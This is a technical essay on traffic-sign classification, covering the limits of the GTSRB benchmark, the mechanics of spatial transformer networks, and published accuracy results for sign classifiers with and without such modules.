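The committee outperformed the best person mainly on speed-limit signs. These signs accounted for more than 70% of that person's errors, especially at low resolution. The person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels, whereas the committee made some on large, close signs, perhaps because of motion blur. A driver also sees a sign in its surroundings and watches it grow over several seconds, so the committee's lead on single small crops does not show that it would outperform a driver.

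### How much tilt and shift the crops contain

GTSRB's bounding boxes come from annotators, so they are much better centred on the sign than a detector's. Each image includes a margin of 10% around the sign, or 5 pixels if that is more. The sign is in the middle of the image unless it was so near the edge of the camera frame that the margin was cut short on one side. Every image, including the test images, comes with the coordinates of its box.

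IDSIA's team used these coordinates to crop out the margin, then resized the sign to 48 by 48 pixels. This removes nearly all the shift and all the variation in size. It also removes part of the perspective distortion, because a sign seen from the side looks narrower than it is tall, and resizing stretches it back into a square. Rotation and shear remain. Using the annotations therefore already made much of the correction that a spatial transformer is supposed to make.

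Two of the committee's 68 errors were on images with an inaccurate bounding box, which left the sign off-centre. People read both images easily. Two cases are weak evidence, but one would expect more such errors with a real detector, whose boxes are less exact.

How far the signs lean is harder to establish, because the annotation files contain no angles. Stallkamp and colleagues do mention rotation among the difficulties of the task. Large angles are probably rare, since they filmed from a car whose roll adds only a few degrees, and a tilt of 10 degrees or more requires a damaged or loose sign. If one sign in a hundred leaned that far, the test set would contain about four such signs.

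The result of the organisers' own baseline also suggests that not many of the signs are crooked or off-centre. The baseline uses histograms of oriented gradients, which divide a 40-by-40-pixel picture into small fixed cells and record the direction of the edges in each. A linear classifier then uses weighted sums of these values to pick the class. Turning or shifting a sign moves its edges into different cells, so this method should cope badly with large distortions, yet it classified 95.68% of the test images correctly.

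A high score on GTSRB is therefore weak evidence of robustness to larger rotations and shifts. If exactly one sign in the test set leaned by 20 degrees, and a network misread all 30 images of that sign and nothing else, it would score 99.76%. The top entry on the leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, a network with three spatial transformers, scores 99.71%.

Measuring geometric robustness on GTSRB requires artificially distorted images, and the narrow margin around each sign also limits these distortions. A 60-pixel-wide sign with a 6-pixel margin can move by 10% of its width before its edge leaves the crop. Even a smaller shift uncovers a strip on the opposite side that the software must fill, for instance with black, and both the strip and the shift might affect a network's prediction.

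### How small a difference the test can resolve

On 12,630 images, 99.71% means about 37 errors. Another published network has 99.65%, or about 44. If the test images were an independent random sample of German signs, the 95% interval around an accuracy a would be

$$a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With a = 0.9971 and n = 12,630 this gives 99.62% to 99.80%, so the other network's score lies inside the interval.

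Testing two networks on the same images allows a more sensitive comparison with McNemar's test. The test uses only the images that exactly one network misread, and checks whether they favour one network by more than chance would explain. But with 37 errors against 44, even this test gives a significant difference only if the networks share nearly all of their errors.

The images are not independent either, because 30 of them show the same sign. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from a single diamond-shaped priority sign. The committee misread about half of its images, those in which overexposure had washed out the yellow centre. Statisticians allow for such clusters by replacing n with an effective sample size,

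$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where m = 30 is the number of images per sign and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images of the same sign. It is 0 if an error on one image makes an error on another no more likely, and 1 if a network always reads all 30 correctly or all 30 wrongly. The overexposed sign alone is enough to put ρ for the committee at roughly 0.1. The 12,630 images are then worth about 3,200 independent ones, and with the same ρ the interval around 99.71% widens to about 99.5% to 99.9%.

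The same problem affects the comparison between the committee and the best person. Stallkamp and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.014, McNemar's test), but they treat the images as independent. The images come in clusters of 30, so this p-value overstates the evidence that the committee was better.

Results on the final test set also call for caution because its labels have been public since August 2011. Researchers can now check as many versions of a network against them as they like, which the organisers had tried to prevent in the online stage. The organisers' website has accepted no new results since July 2020.

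### How a random split leaks signs into validation

While developing a network, researchers hold back part of the training data, the validation set, to choose between designs and decide when to stop training. They often pick 20% of the images at random, but this works poorly on GTSRB because it splits tracks between the two sets. For an average validation image, about 23 of the other 29 images of the same physical sign stay in the training set, often including the frames just before and after it.

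The network can then succeed by recognising that particular sign, with its stickers, background and lighting. If the post leans by 12 degrees, it also leans by about 12 degrees in the training images, so the validation score barely measures how well the network handles unfamiliar tilts. The score can approach 100% for a network that does clearly worse on new signs, and a researcher who relies on it may choose the wrong design.

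Assigning each track entirely to one part of the split prevents this leak. This is easy because the training files keep each track's images together. The official test set doesn't have this leak, but pooling all 51,839 images and splitting them again at random reintroduces it.

### Wrong labels

With only 37 errors left, a few wrong labels could decide which network leads. It is unclear whether anyone has systematically audited GTSRB's labels, but recent audits of other collections found many mistakes. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses 30,908 records from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which 8.09% of the original labels disagree with the corrected ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) shows clear errors in KITTI and Cityscapes, two collections of street scenes.

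GTSRB's test labels are almost certainly more accurate than ImageNet's. A network agrees with 99.71% of them, so at most 0.29% can be wrong, unless the network has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes. The annotators also had an easier task than ImageNet's, because they had far fewer classes to choose from and could see the full camera image.

The few wrong labels are likely to be among the remaining errors, however. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined images that models tend to get wrong, and in one check an annotator judged 41% of 143 such images to be mislabeled. If a quarter of the 37 errors on GTSRB were due to wrong labels, they would outnumber the seven errors that separate 99.71% from 99.65%. Someone would have to inspect each of the 37 images to find out.

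### What larger benchmarks add

All of GTSRB's signs are German, and even its rarest class has nine of them. CRTS, a 2025 benchmark, covers more countries. It has over 190,000 images from ten existing collections, but includes only the 46 sign types that these have in common. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) present TS-1M, a larger benchmark with 454 classes and about 1.27 million images, including artificially altered copies. They trained 19 models on it, from small convolutional networks to large models that combine images with text, and these scored between 91.6% and 95.3% on the full test set.

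Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between countries by training models without one collection or any other images from its region, then testing them on that collection. When GTSRB was left out, accuracy ranged from 90.1% to 95.0%. The best of these models had about 17 times the error rate of the network that reached 99.71% after training on German signs.

Part of this gap may come from the class list rather than the models' vision. The models had to choose among 454 classes, and the German classes may not match the common list perfectly. Seventeen of the 19 models were within about one percentage point of each other, which suggests a shared obstacle, such as the class list or sign designs specific to Germany.

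Rare classes were harder for the models, which scored between 80.9% and 92.9% on classes with fewer than 40 test images and correspondingly few training images. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which include most pictures of the 80 km/h sign in the earlier example, they scored between 83.3% and 93.1%, and every model did worse than on the full test set. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures before it was trained on signs, was the best model in all of these tests except GTSRB, where several others did slightly better.

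The scores on the full test set may be too high, as they are on random splits of GTSRB, because different photographs of one physical sign may appear in both the training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues keep each original image and its altered copies on the same side of the split, but they do not mention doing so for these photographs. The transfer tests avoid this problem because they exclude the whole region from training.

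Like GTSRB, TS-1M has no special test set that varies only a sign's tilt or position, although about a tenth of its images are copies that software rotated, shifted, rescaled or flipped.

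## How a spatial transformer works

The rotated and shifted copies in TS-1M help train a classifier to recognise crooked signs, whereas a spatial transformer corrects the crop before classification. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the module in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015). A localisation network first predicts the numbers that describe the transformation, called θ (theta). A grid generator then uses θ to calculate where in the crop each pixel of the corrected picture comes from, and a sampler reads the colours at those places.

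For example, the sign in a 48 by 48 pixel crop might be turned 20 degrees clockwise and sit too far to the right by a tenth of the crop's width. Jaderberg and colleagues use coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across the crop, so this shift is 0.2. The y axis points down, as usual for images.

### The localisation network predicts six numbers

The localisation network can be any network whose last layer outputs the transformation's parameters instead of class scores. *Spatial Transformer Networks Tutorial* (Hamrouni, 2017) builds a typical one for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Two convolutional layers with pooling reduce each image to ten feature maps of 3 by 3 values. A fully connected layer, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer, reduces these 90 values to 32, and the last layer reduces them to the six transformation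 parameters. The localisation network has about 5,500 trainable numbers, compared with about 21,800 in the classifier that follows it.

For the example crop, the ideal output is

$$\theta=\begin{bmatrix}0.940&-0.342&0.2\\0.342&0.940&0\end{bmatrix}$$

where 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The symbol θ₁₂ stands for the number in row 1 and column 2, here −0.342, and likewise for the others. The network does not output the affine matrix's bottom row, which is always 0, 0, 1.

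### The grid generator finds the place to read

The corrected picture is a regular grid of pixels. For the pixel at position (xᵗ, yᵗ) in this output, the grid generator calculates a source position (xˢ, yˢ) in the crop:

xˢ = θ₁₁ · xᵗ + θ₁₂ · yᵗ + θ₁₃

yˢ = θ₂₁ · xᵗ + θ₂₂ · yᵗ + θ₂₃

The output point (0.5, 0), halfway between the centre and the right edge, gives

xˢ = 0.940 · 0.5 − 0.342 · 0 + 0.2 = 0.670

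yˢ = 0.342 · 0.5 + 0.940 · 0 + 0 = 0.171

So the sampler reads this pixel's value from a point a little lower and further right in the crop, where the clockwise turn and the shift have moved that part of the sign.

The matrix therefore describes the distortion, not the correction. The source positions form a grid turned 20 degrees clockwise and shifted right, so it lies exactly over the crooked sign. The sampler reads the values at these positions and places them on the upright output grid, so the sign comes out upright. Scale works the same way. With θ₁₁ = θ₂₂ = 0.5 and zeros elsewhere, the source positions cover only the middle half of the crop in each direction, so the output shows that part at twice the size.

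### Why the mapping runs from output to input

Moving each pixel of the crop to its corrected position works badly, as the textbook chapter *Warping and resampling* explains. The new positions rarely coincide with the pixels of the output grid. Stretching the picture leaves some output pixels without a value, and compressing it puts several values on the same pixel.

Suppose a sign fills the middle 24 by 24 pixels of the crop and the transformer enlarges it to 48 by 48. Moving each of the sign's 576 pixels to a new position would fill at most 576 of the 2,304 output pixels, leaving at least three quarters of them empty. Starting from each output pixel and looking up the matching position in the input fills every output pixel exactly once.

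Ordinary image software also uses backward mapping. *Geometric Image Transformations*, part of the documentation for the widely used image-processing library OpenCV, explains that a user may specify the forward mapping, but the library inverts it before computing any pixel values. A spatial transformer doesn't need this inversion, because its localisation network learns to predict the backward mapping directly.

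### The sampler interpolates between four pixels

The source position usually falls between pixels. If the centres of the crop's pixels are numbered from 0 to 47 in each direction, then −1 corresponds to 0 and 1 corresponds to 47, so

x = (xˢ + 1) · 47 / 2

and likewise for y. The point (0.670, 0.171) becomes pixel position (39.24, 27.52). Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

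$$V_i=\sum_{n}\sum_{m}U_{nm}\,\max(0,1-|x_i-m|)\,\max(0,1-|y_i-n|)$$

Here U_nm is the value of the crop at row n and column m, and V_i is the value of output pixel i. The sums run over the whole crop, but every pixel at least one column or row away from the reading point gets a weight of zero. The brightness values in this example are invented.

| Column, row | Weight | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
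| 39, 27 | 0.76 · 0.48 = 0.365 | 200 |
| 40, 27 | 0.24 · 0.48 = 0.116 | 120 |
| 39, 28 | 0.76 · 0.52 = 0.394 | 180 |
| 40, 28 | 0.24 · 0.52 = 0.125 | 80 |

The weights add up to one, and the output pixel gets a brightness of about 168. In a colour picture, the sampler uses the same positions and weights for red, green and blue.

Some output pixels have source positions outside the crop. In the example, the source position for the output's upper right corner is (1.48, −0.60), beyond the crop's right edge. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, the sampling function *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample* returns zero there by default, which is usually black. The missing image content matters more when a network aligns a sign in several steps.

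Numbering the centres from 0 to 47 is one of two conventions. Since version 1.3, PyTorch has by default placed −1 and 1 at the outer edges of the border pixels instead of at their centres, which moves the same source point to (39.58, 27.60), a third of a pixel further right. A network can work with either convention, but switching conventions between training and use would introduce a small error in every picture.

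### The gradient with respect to the sampling point

Training requires the loss to have a derivative with respect to every parameter in the network, including those in the localisation network. The sampler makes this possible because its output brightness changes gradually as the reading point moves.

Let a and b be the fractional parts of x and y, here 0.24 and 0.52. Call the four pixel values U₀₀ (top left), U₁₀ (top right), U₀₁ (bottom left) and U₁₁ (bottom right). Between these four pixel centres the sampling formula becomes

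V = (1 − a)(1 − b) U₀₀ + a(1 − b) U₁₀ + (1 − a) b U₀₁ + a b U₁₁

Moving the point sideways changes only a, so the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}=(1-b)(U_{10}-U_{00})+b\,(U_{11}-U_{01})$$

This is the right pixel's brightness minus the left pixel's, as a weighted average over the two rows. With the values in the table, it is 0.48 · (120 − 200) + 0.52 · (80 − 180), or about −90 brightness units per pixel. The corresponding vertical formula gives about −25, so the output pixel becomes darker if the reading point moves right or down.

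The derivative jumps when the reading point crosses from one group of four pixels to the next, so when the point is exactly on a pixel centre, the software has to use the slope from one side. At the start of training, every reading point sits on a pixel centre if the output is the same size as the crop, but using a one-sided slope does no harm in practice.

The shift parameter θ₁₃ moves the reading point by 47/2 = 23.5 pixels per unit. An increase of 0.01 moves it 0.235 pixels to the right and darkens this output pixel by about 21 units. The loss L depends on θ₁₃ through every output pixel, so the chain rule adds up their contributions:

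$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{13}}=23.5\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i},\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{11}}=23.5\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_i}\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial x_i}\,x_i^t$$

For a colour picture, there is also a sum over the channels. The second formula contains the extra factor xᵗ because rotating or scaling the grid moves points near its edge further than points near its centre.

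### How class labels train the localisation network

The localisation network's only training signal is the class label, which is compared with the classifier's output. The network is not given the angle of a tilted sign, and GTSRB's annotations do not include it.

Suppose the classifier gives the crooked crop a softmax score of 0.5 for "80", the true class. The loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Backpropagation through the classifier gives ∂L/∂V for each pixel of the corrected picture, and the sign of this derivative shows whether making the pixel brighter or darker would lower the loss. The sampler's derivative then shows how the pixel's brightness changes as its reading point moves. If the pixel in the example should be darker, its reading point should move right, so this pixel's contribution to the update increases θ₁₃. Other pixels' contributions may decrease it, and the sum of all contributions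 determines which way θ₁₃ changes.

The chain rule continues from θ into the localisation network. For any of its weights w,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\frac{\partial\theta_k}{\partial w}$$

Gradient descent changes the weights w, not the θ of this crop. Over thousands of crops, the network learns to link a tilted sign's appearance to the θ that makes the sign easier to classify. After training, it predicts θ for a new crop in a single pass, without a label or a search.

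The classifier changes in the same training steps, so the two networks adapt to each other. If the localisation network changes quickly, the classifier receives differently aligned pictures at every step. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore updated the localisation network more slowly than the rest in two of their experiments, at a tenth of the usual step size for house numbers and a ten-thousandth for photographs of birds. Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) found in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* that deeper localisation networks were difficult to train unless they shared parameters with the classifier. They also proved that a transformer that works on feature maps inside the classifier cannot in general produce invariance.

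### Why training starts at the identity

Small random initial weights, the usual choice for neural networks, would suit the last layer of the localisation network poorly, because its six outputs would then describe a random transformation. That transformation might sample mostly outside the crop or mirror the sign. If θ₁₁θ₂₂ − θ₁₂θ₂₁ is zero, all the source positions fall on a single line and the output is just stripes. The classifier can learn nothing from such images, so its gradients give the localisation network no useful direction.

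Jaderberg and colleagues instead initialize this layer's weights to zero and its constant terms to 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. This makes θ the identity transformation for every crop, so the module passes each crop on unchanged and the STN initially computes the same output as the classifier alone. Training then moves θ away from the identity where this lowers the loss.

Because the last layer's weights start at zero, the first update changes only that layer of the localisation network. The derivatives for the earlier layers pass through those weights, so they are zero too. The change to the last layer's constant terms adjusts the correction equally for all crops, for example by adding a slight zoom, while the change to its weights makes the correction depend on the crop. The earlier layers start learning at the second step.

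A good start does not prevent a collapse later on. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, describe instability as a persistent problem of these networks and propose limiting the transformation. Their localisation network predicts the angle, scale, shear and shift separately and squeezes each into a permitted range. For the angle the formula is

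angle = λπ · tanh(μ)

where μ is the network's raw output and tanh is a function that always stays between −1 and 1. With λ = 1/12 the module can turn a picture by at most 15 degrees. Because the scale cannot reach zero, the picture cannot shrink to a line or a point.

They tested this on photographs of moths from Ecuador, which they sheared, rotated and rescaled. Accuracy was 65.4% with a transformer that predicted the six matrix entries directly, 69.8% with an existing design that predicted the angle, scale and other parameters separately, and between 72.5% and 72.8% with their own network. Their design also differs from the others in other ways, such as sharing layers with the classifier. But when they removed its components one at a time on a second set of moths, accuracy fell most after they replaced the bounded parameters with raw matrix entries. For traffic signs, a limit on the angle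 would be easy to choose because the engineers have to state the range of tilts anyway.

### Why large misalignments are hard to learn

The sampler's derivative depends on four pixels. If all four have the same brightness, it is zero, however close the sign's digits may be.

At the start of training, the sampler reads the output point (0.5, 0) at pixel position (35.25, 23.5), but the matching part of the crooked sign is 5.7 pixels away, at (39.24, 27.52). If the digit strokes are 3 pixels wide, the reading point probably lies on plain white background, or beside a different stroke that moves it in the wrong direction. For a sign tilted by 2 degrees and shifted by 0.02, the same point would be off by only 0.6 pixels. It would then lie on or next to the right stroke, and its derivative would usually point in the right direction.

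The circular red rim of a speed-limit sign has the strongest edges in the picture, but it looks the same at any rotation. A spatial transformer can therefore use the rim to estimate only the sign's shift and scale, and has to estimate the rotation from the digits.

The basin of convergence is the range of starting positions from which gradient descent finds the right alignment. In *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how bilinear sampling limits this range. They randomly distorted pictures, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees for rotation, then used gradient descent to adjust the parameters of one transformation at a time to match each picture to its target. The test had no classifier, so any failure came from the sampler and its gradients. Bilinear sampling failed more often than their own sampler even at full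 resolution, and failed almost completely when the output was an eighth of the original width.

For each output pixel, their sampler reads eight additional points scattered at random around the main one, typically within about one output pixel, and fits a plane to the brightness of these points by least squares. The slope of the plane replaces the difference between immediate neighbours, so a dark stroke a few pixels away can affect the gradient. The extra reading slows the sampler to 67% of the bilinear sampler's speed in the forward pass and 40% in the backward pass.

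The gradient is useful only over a narrow range of misalignments, which makes training harder but does not prevent it. Jaderberg and colleagues trained spatial transformers with ordinary bilinear sampling on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction. This probably works because the training set also contains many mildly distorted images, for which the gradient is useful. What the localisation network learns from images tilted by 5 degrees may help it partly correct those tilted by 15 degrees, leaving an error small enough for the gradient to be useful there too.

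### Which transformations to allow

The designer chooses the family of transformations in advance. It can be any family for which the source positions are differentiable with respect to the parameters. Jaderberg and colleagues describe four that are relevant here.

| Version | Numbers in θ | Can correct | Cannot correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 3 | Shift, size | Tilt, oblique view |
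| Affine | 6 | Also tilt and shear | Converging edges |
| Projective | 8 | Any view of a flat sign | Bends and dents |
| Thin-plate spline, 16 points | 32 | Also smooth bends | Sharp creases, hidden parts |

The attention version predicts one scale s and a shift, with the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix}s&0&t_x\\0&s&t_y\end{bmatrix}$$

It selects a window of the image by shifting and zooming. For a traffic sign, it can correct errors in the position and size of the detector's box, but it cannot rotate the image to straighten a sign that leans by 20 degrees.

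The projective version uses the homography described earlier, which divides by h₃₁x + h₃₂y + 1. If the predicted h₃₁ and h₃₂ are too large, this denominator can approach zero inside the picture and send the source positions far outside the crop.

A thin-plate spline imitates a thin metal sheet held by pins. The localisation network predicts where each of 16 pins goes, and the rest of the sheet bends as little as possible. In formula, a point p goes to

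$$f(p)=Ap+t+\sum_{i=1}^{16}w_i\,\phi(\lVert p-c_i\rVert),\qquad\phi(r)=r^2\log r$$

The first two terms are an affine transformation, and the sum adds the bending. Here c_i is the position of pin i, and the weights w_i come from solving a small system of linear equations based on the pins' displacements. Every pin affects the whole picture, so a bad prediction for one corner also distorts the digits in the middle.

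A larger family of transformations can correct more distortions but gives the localisation network more to learn. Jaderberg and colleagues got similar accuracy with affine transformations and fixed-size windows in their bird experiment, which used 6,000 training photographs. Affine transformations are the natural choice for traffic signs because the converging edges they cannot correct matter only within about 10 m of the sign. A designer who expects mainly tilt and poorly placed bounding boxes can restrict the transformation further to rotation, uniform scaling and a shift, which takes four numbers.

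### Aliasing when the output is smaller than the input

The corrected picture need not be as large as the crop. A smaller output makes the classifier faster, but bilinear sampling can then skip over parts of the sign. The distance between neighbouring source positions, in pixels of the crop, is

d = s · (W_in − 1) / (W_out − 1)

where W_in and W_out are the widths of the crop and the output. If the transformer reduces a whole 48-pixel crop (s = 1) to 12 pixels, d is 4.3. The 144 output pixels each use four input pixels at most, so at least three quarters of the crop has no influence on the result.

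Details finer than this spacing can produce patterns that are not on the sign, an effect known as aliasing. For example, thin stripes, such as the narrow diagonal lines across a German end-of-restriction sign, can turn into broad bands. Which pixels the sampler skips also depends on the exact position of the grid, so moving the sign by a single pixel can change the output noticeably, which undermines the stability that the transformer is supposed to provide.

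The remedy in *Warping and resampling* is to average before shrinking. The sampler's weighting function k, which for bilinear sampling is max(0, 1 − |t|), has to become wider in proportion to the spacing:

$$k_d(t)=\frac{1}{d}\,k\!\left(\frac{t}{d}\right)$$

Each output pixel then averages over the whole area it represents. Jaderberg and colleagues used a simpler method in some of their digit tests. Their sampler produced a full-size image, and a pooling layer then averaged blocks of 2 by 2 pixels.

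Zooming in reduces aliasing because d also depends on s. The bird classifier in "Spatial Transformer Networks" reads windows half as wide as a 448-pixel photograph and outputs them at 224 pixels, so d is about 1 and the sampler skips no pixels. Most road signs appear small in the image, and their crops have to be enlarged for the classifier. Aliasing is mainly a risk for nearby signs and for systems that shrink every crop to save computing time.

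Jiang and colleagues tested how the width of the corrected image affects the error rate on GTSRB. They placed a spatial transformer in front of a classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 units and no convolution. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified.

| | 50 pixels | 25 pixels | 12 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformer | 12.37 | 12.88 | 20.85 | 45.88 |
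| Bilinear sampler | 6.29 | 6.50 | 7.95 | 15.31 |
| Sampler of Jiang and colleagues | 6.08 | 6.48 | 7.13 | 10.89 |

The two samplers differ by about three images out of 12,630 at 25 pixels, a negligible difference, but by more than 500 at 6 pixels. The wider sampler averages over a larger area and also supplies better gradients, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also provides little evidence about strong classifiers, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a weak one to keep it from learning to handle the distortions by itself.

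### The digit experiments of 2015

Most of the original evidence for the module came from images of digits. Jaderberg and colleagues distorted MNIST in several ways and compared networks with and without a spatial transformer. All the networks had about 400,000 trainable parameters, so those with a transformer had a smaller classifier. The results below are the convolutional networks' errors in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

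| Distortion | Plain network | Affine | Projective | Thin-plate spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 90° either way | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rotation up to 45°, scaling and shift | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Perspective | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Elastic bending | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The transformer lowered the error in every row, but the choice of transformation family made hardly any difference. The affine version even matched the projective one on perspective distortions. On a test set of 10,000 digits, the size of MNIST's own, a difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten digits, which could be chance.

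A harder test placed each digit at random in a 60-by-60-pixel picture with six fragments of other digits. The plain convolutional network misread 3.5% of the digits, and the one with a transformer misread 1.7%. Adding a transformer to a fully connected network cut its error rate much more, from 13.2% to 2.0%. Such a network has no convolution or pooling and so no built-in tolerance of shifts, which the transformer largely provided.

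The results on photographs of house numbers are closer to driving conditions. With tight crops of 64 pixels, the plain network misread 4.0% of the numbers and the network with one transformer misread 3.7%. With looser crops of 128 pixels, which included more of the surroundings, the plain network's error rate rose to 5.6%, while the transformer network's rose only to 3.9%. The transformer therefore helped more when the crop was poor, as crops from a detector often are.

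These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and the digits were far simpler than road scenes. The test distortions also came from the same ranges as the training distortions. A network can have a low average error over random tilts and still misread a particular digit at some tilts.

### The mean pose, and what the loss leaves open

The transformers in the digit tests turned their inputs into upright digits of a standard size, although nobody had specified which angle was upright. This standard position, size and angle is called the canonical pose. Jaderberg and colleagues report that it was the mean pose of the training data. The mean was upright because they had rotated the digits equally far in both directions. If every sign in a training set leaned 10 degrees to the right, the module would presumably output signs with that lean, and the classifier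 would learn to recognize them at that angle.

For exact invariance, the localisation network would have to respond to a distortion g of the crop x by applying the same distortion to its source positions:

$$A_{\theta(gx)}=g\,A_{\theta(x)}$$

where A_θ is the predicted matrix with its bottom row restored. Even then, interpolation errors and lost edges would leave small differences between the corrected pictures. The training loss does not contain this condition. It never compares the corrected pictures of two versions of one sign, only the final class with the label.

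The gradient therefore shrinks once the classifier can recognize tilted signs without correction. If it already gives the correct class a score of 0.999 for a sign tilted by 10 degrees, the loss is 0.001 and straightening the sign would barely reduce it, so the module may well leave the sign tilted. Schmidt and colleagues accordingly state that spatial transformers have no mathematical guarantee of equivariance.

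They also saw a more complete failure, known as mode collapse. When they added their module to a classifier for medical images, the module sometimes predicted nearly the same transformation for every image. Yet on most of the 12 datasets, accuracy was about as good as without the module, or better. Accuracy on ordinary test images is therefore not enough to tell whether a spatial transformer straightens anything. A more direct check is to rotate a crop by known angles and see whether the predicted angle changes accordingly.

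## What spatial transformers add to accuracy on traffic signs

Between 2015 and 2018, several researchers added spatial transformers to traffic-sign classifiers and tested them on undistorted GTSRB images. Their networks are small by today's standards, but much of the case for using the module in sign classifiers still rests on their results.

### The first results, in 2015

A few months after Jaderberg and colleagues introduced spatial transformers, the image-recognition company Moodstocks tried them on GTSRB, adding two to a single network like those in IDSIA's winning committee. Moodstocks' *The power of Spatial Transformer Networks* reports 99.61% accuracy after 14 epochs (passes through the training images). The project's results table, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *gtsrb.torch*, gives 99.67% after 26 epochs.

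The same table gives 98.85% for a network without a transformer and 99.46% for one with a single transformer. That is about 145 errors without a transformer and 68 with one, compared with 42 with two. But the network with one transformer also had wider convolutional layers than the others, and the training commands set the number of epochs only for the network with two. Training length may matter at this level of accuracy, because the network with two transformers made about eight fewer errors after 26 epochs than after 14.

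Later in 2015, Mrinal Haloi of the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati claimed 99.81% accuracy in the preprint *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks*. He put four spatial transformers into a version of GoogLeNet, a network whose "inception" modules apply filters of several sizes side by side and join the resulting feature maps. He also added another branch of small filters to each module to pick up fine detail. With Google's original module, the accuracy was 99.57%.

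Haloi's table labels this second figure as the proposed method with Google's inception module, so the network apparently still had its spatial transformers. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition*, a master's thesis by Cadene (2016), took the figure for the result without them. The difference of 0.24 percentage points would then measure the effect of Haloi's change to the inception module. Haloi reported no run without transformers, so his results don't show what they add.

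The 99.81% is also inconsistent with Haloi's own scores for each group of signs. His network classified 99.72% of the blue mandatory signs correctly and at least 99.86% of every other group. For the total to be as low as 99.81%, more than a third of the test images would have to show mandatory signs, but only about a seventh do.

### Why 99.71% counts as the record

Two years later, Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo (2017) reported 99.71% accuracy in *Deep Neural Network for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* and claimed to outperform all previously published methods, but their comparison leaves out Haloi and Moodstocks. They write that, to their knowledge, no peer-reviewed work had yet used a spatial transformer to recognise traffic signs. Haloi's paper was a preprint and Moodstocks had published a blog post, so neither contradicts this. The team did know of the Moodstocks project,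 since the code they later released builds on it.

The 99.71% accuracy was therefore a record among peer-reviewed results and on the official leaderboard, which has since closed to new entries. *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025) credits a 2023 model with 99.91%, or about 11 errors. That model uses an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the image more weight than others.

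The study appeared in *Neural Networks* in 2018 as *Deep neural network for traffic sign recognition systems*, and its abstract gives the same 99.71% figure. The detailed results below come from the July 2017 manuscript.

### Eight placements and four optimisers

Arcos-García and colleagues wanted to know where in a network a spatial transformer helps most. Their base network takes crops of 48 by 48 pixels, with brightness and local contrast evened out. It has three convolutional layers with 200, 250 and 350 filters, each followed by pooling, and two fully connected layers that produce the 43 class scores. An affine transformer can come before any of the convolutional layers. It works on the crop itself before the first layer and on feature maps before the other two. Each of the three positions can be filled or left empty, which gives eight networks.

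The team trained each network with four optimisers, which are rules for updating the weights from the gradients. Plain stochastic gradient descent applies the update rule described earlier to small batches, here of 50 crops. Nesterov's version adds momentum, so each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones. RMSprop and Adam adapt the step size for each weight. The resulting 32 runs lasted 15 epochs each and used no data augmentation, the practice of adding randomly shifted, rotated or rescaled copies of the training images. The table gives the best accuracy of each run in per cent.

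| Transformer before layer | Parameters (millions) | Plain | Nesterov | RMSprop | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 98.31 | 98.33 | 98.66 | 98.81 |
| 1 (the input) | 11.1 | 99.09 | 99.15 | 99.37 | 99.20 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 99.22 | 99.13 | 99.28 | 99.15 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99.02 | 99.04 | 99.11 | 99.39 |
| 1 and 2 | 12.9 | 99.31 | 99.30 | 99.38 | 99.23 |
| 1 and 3 | 12.9 | 99.21 | 99.25 | 99.32 | 99.32 |
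| 2 and 3 | 10.8 | 99.34 | 99.23 | 99.45 | 99.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 14.6 | 99.49 | 99.43 | 99.40 | 99.42 |

With plain gradient descent, one transformer at the input reduced the errors from about 213 to 115, and three reduced them to 64. The team chose plain gradient descent with three transformers, trained the network for longer and reached 99.71% accuracy, or 37 errors, at epoch 21.

### Whether the transformers explain the gain

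The worst of the 28 runs with transformers scored 99.02%, and the best of the four without them scored 98.81%. The improvement from using three transformers instead of none is also too large to be explained by the choice of test signs, even allowing for the 30 similar images of each sign. Adding transformers clearly made this network more accurate, but it is less clear that geometric correction was the reason.

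Three transformers double the number of parameters, from 7.3 to 14.6 million, and add six convolutional layers. A network of that size without transformers might have improved as well. Size doesn't perfectly explain the results in the table, because with plain gradient descent, a transformer before the second layer did better than one at the input (99.22% against 99.09%) although it added fewer than half as many parameters. But the difference is only 16 images and might not recur if someone retrained both networks.

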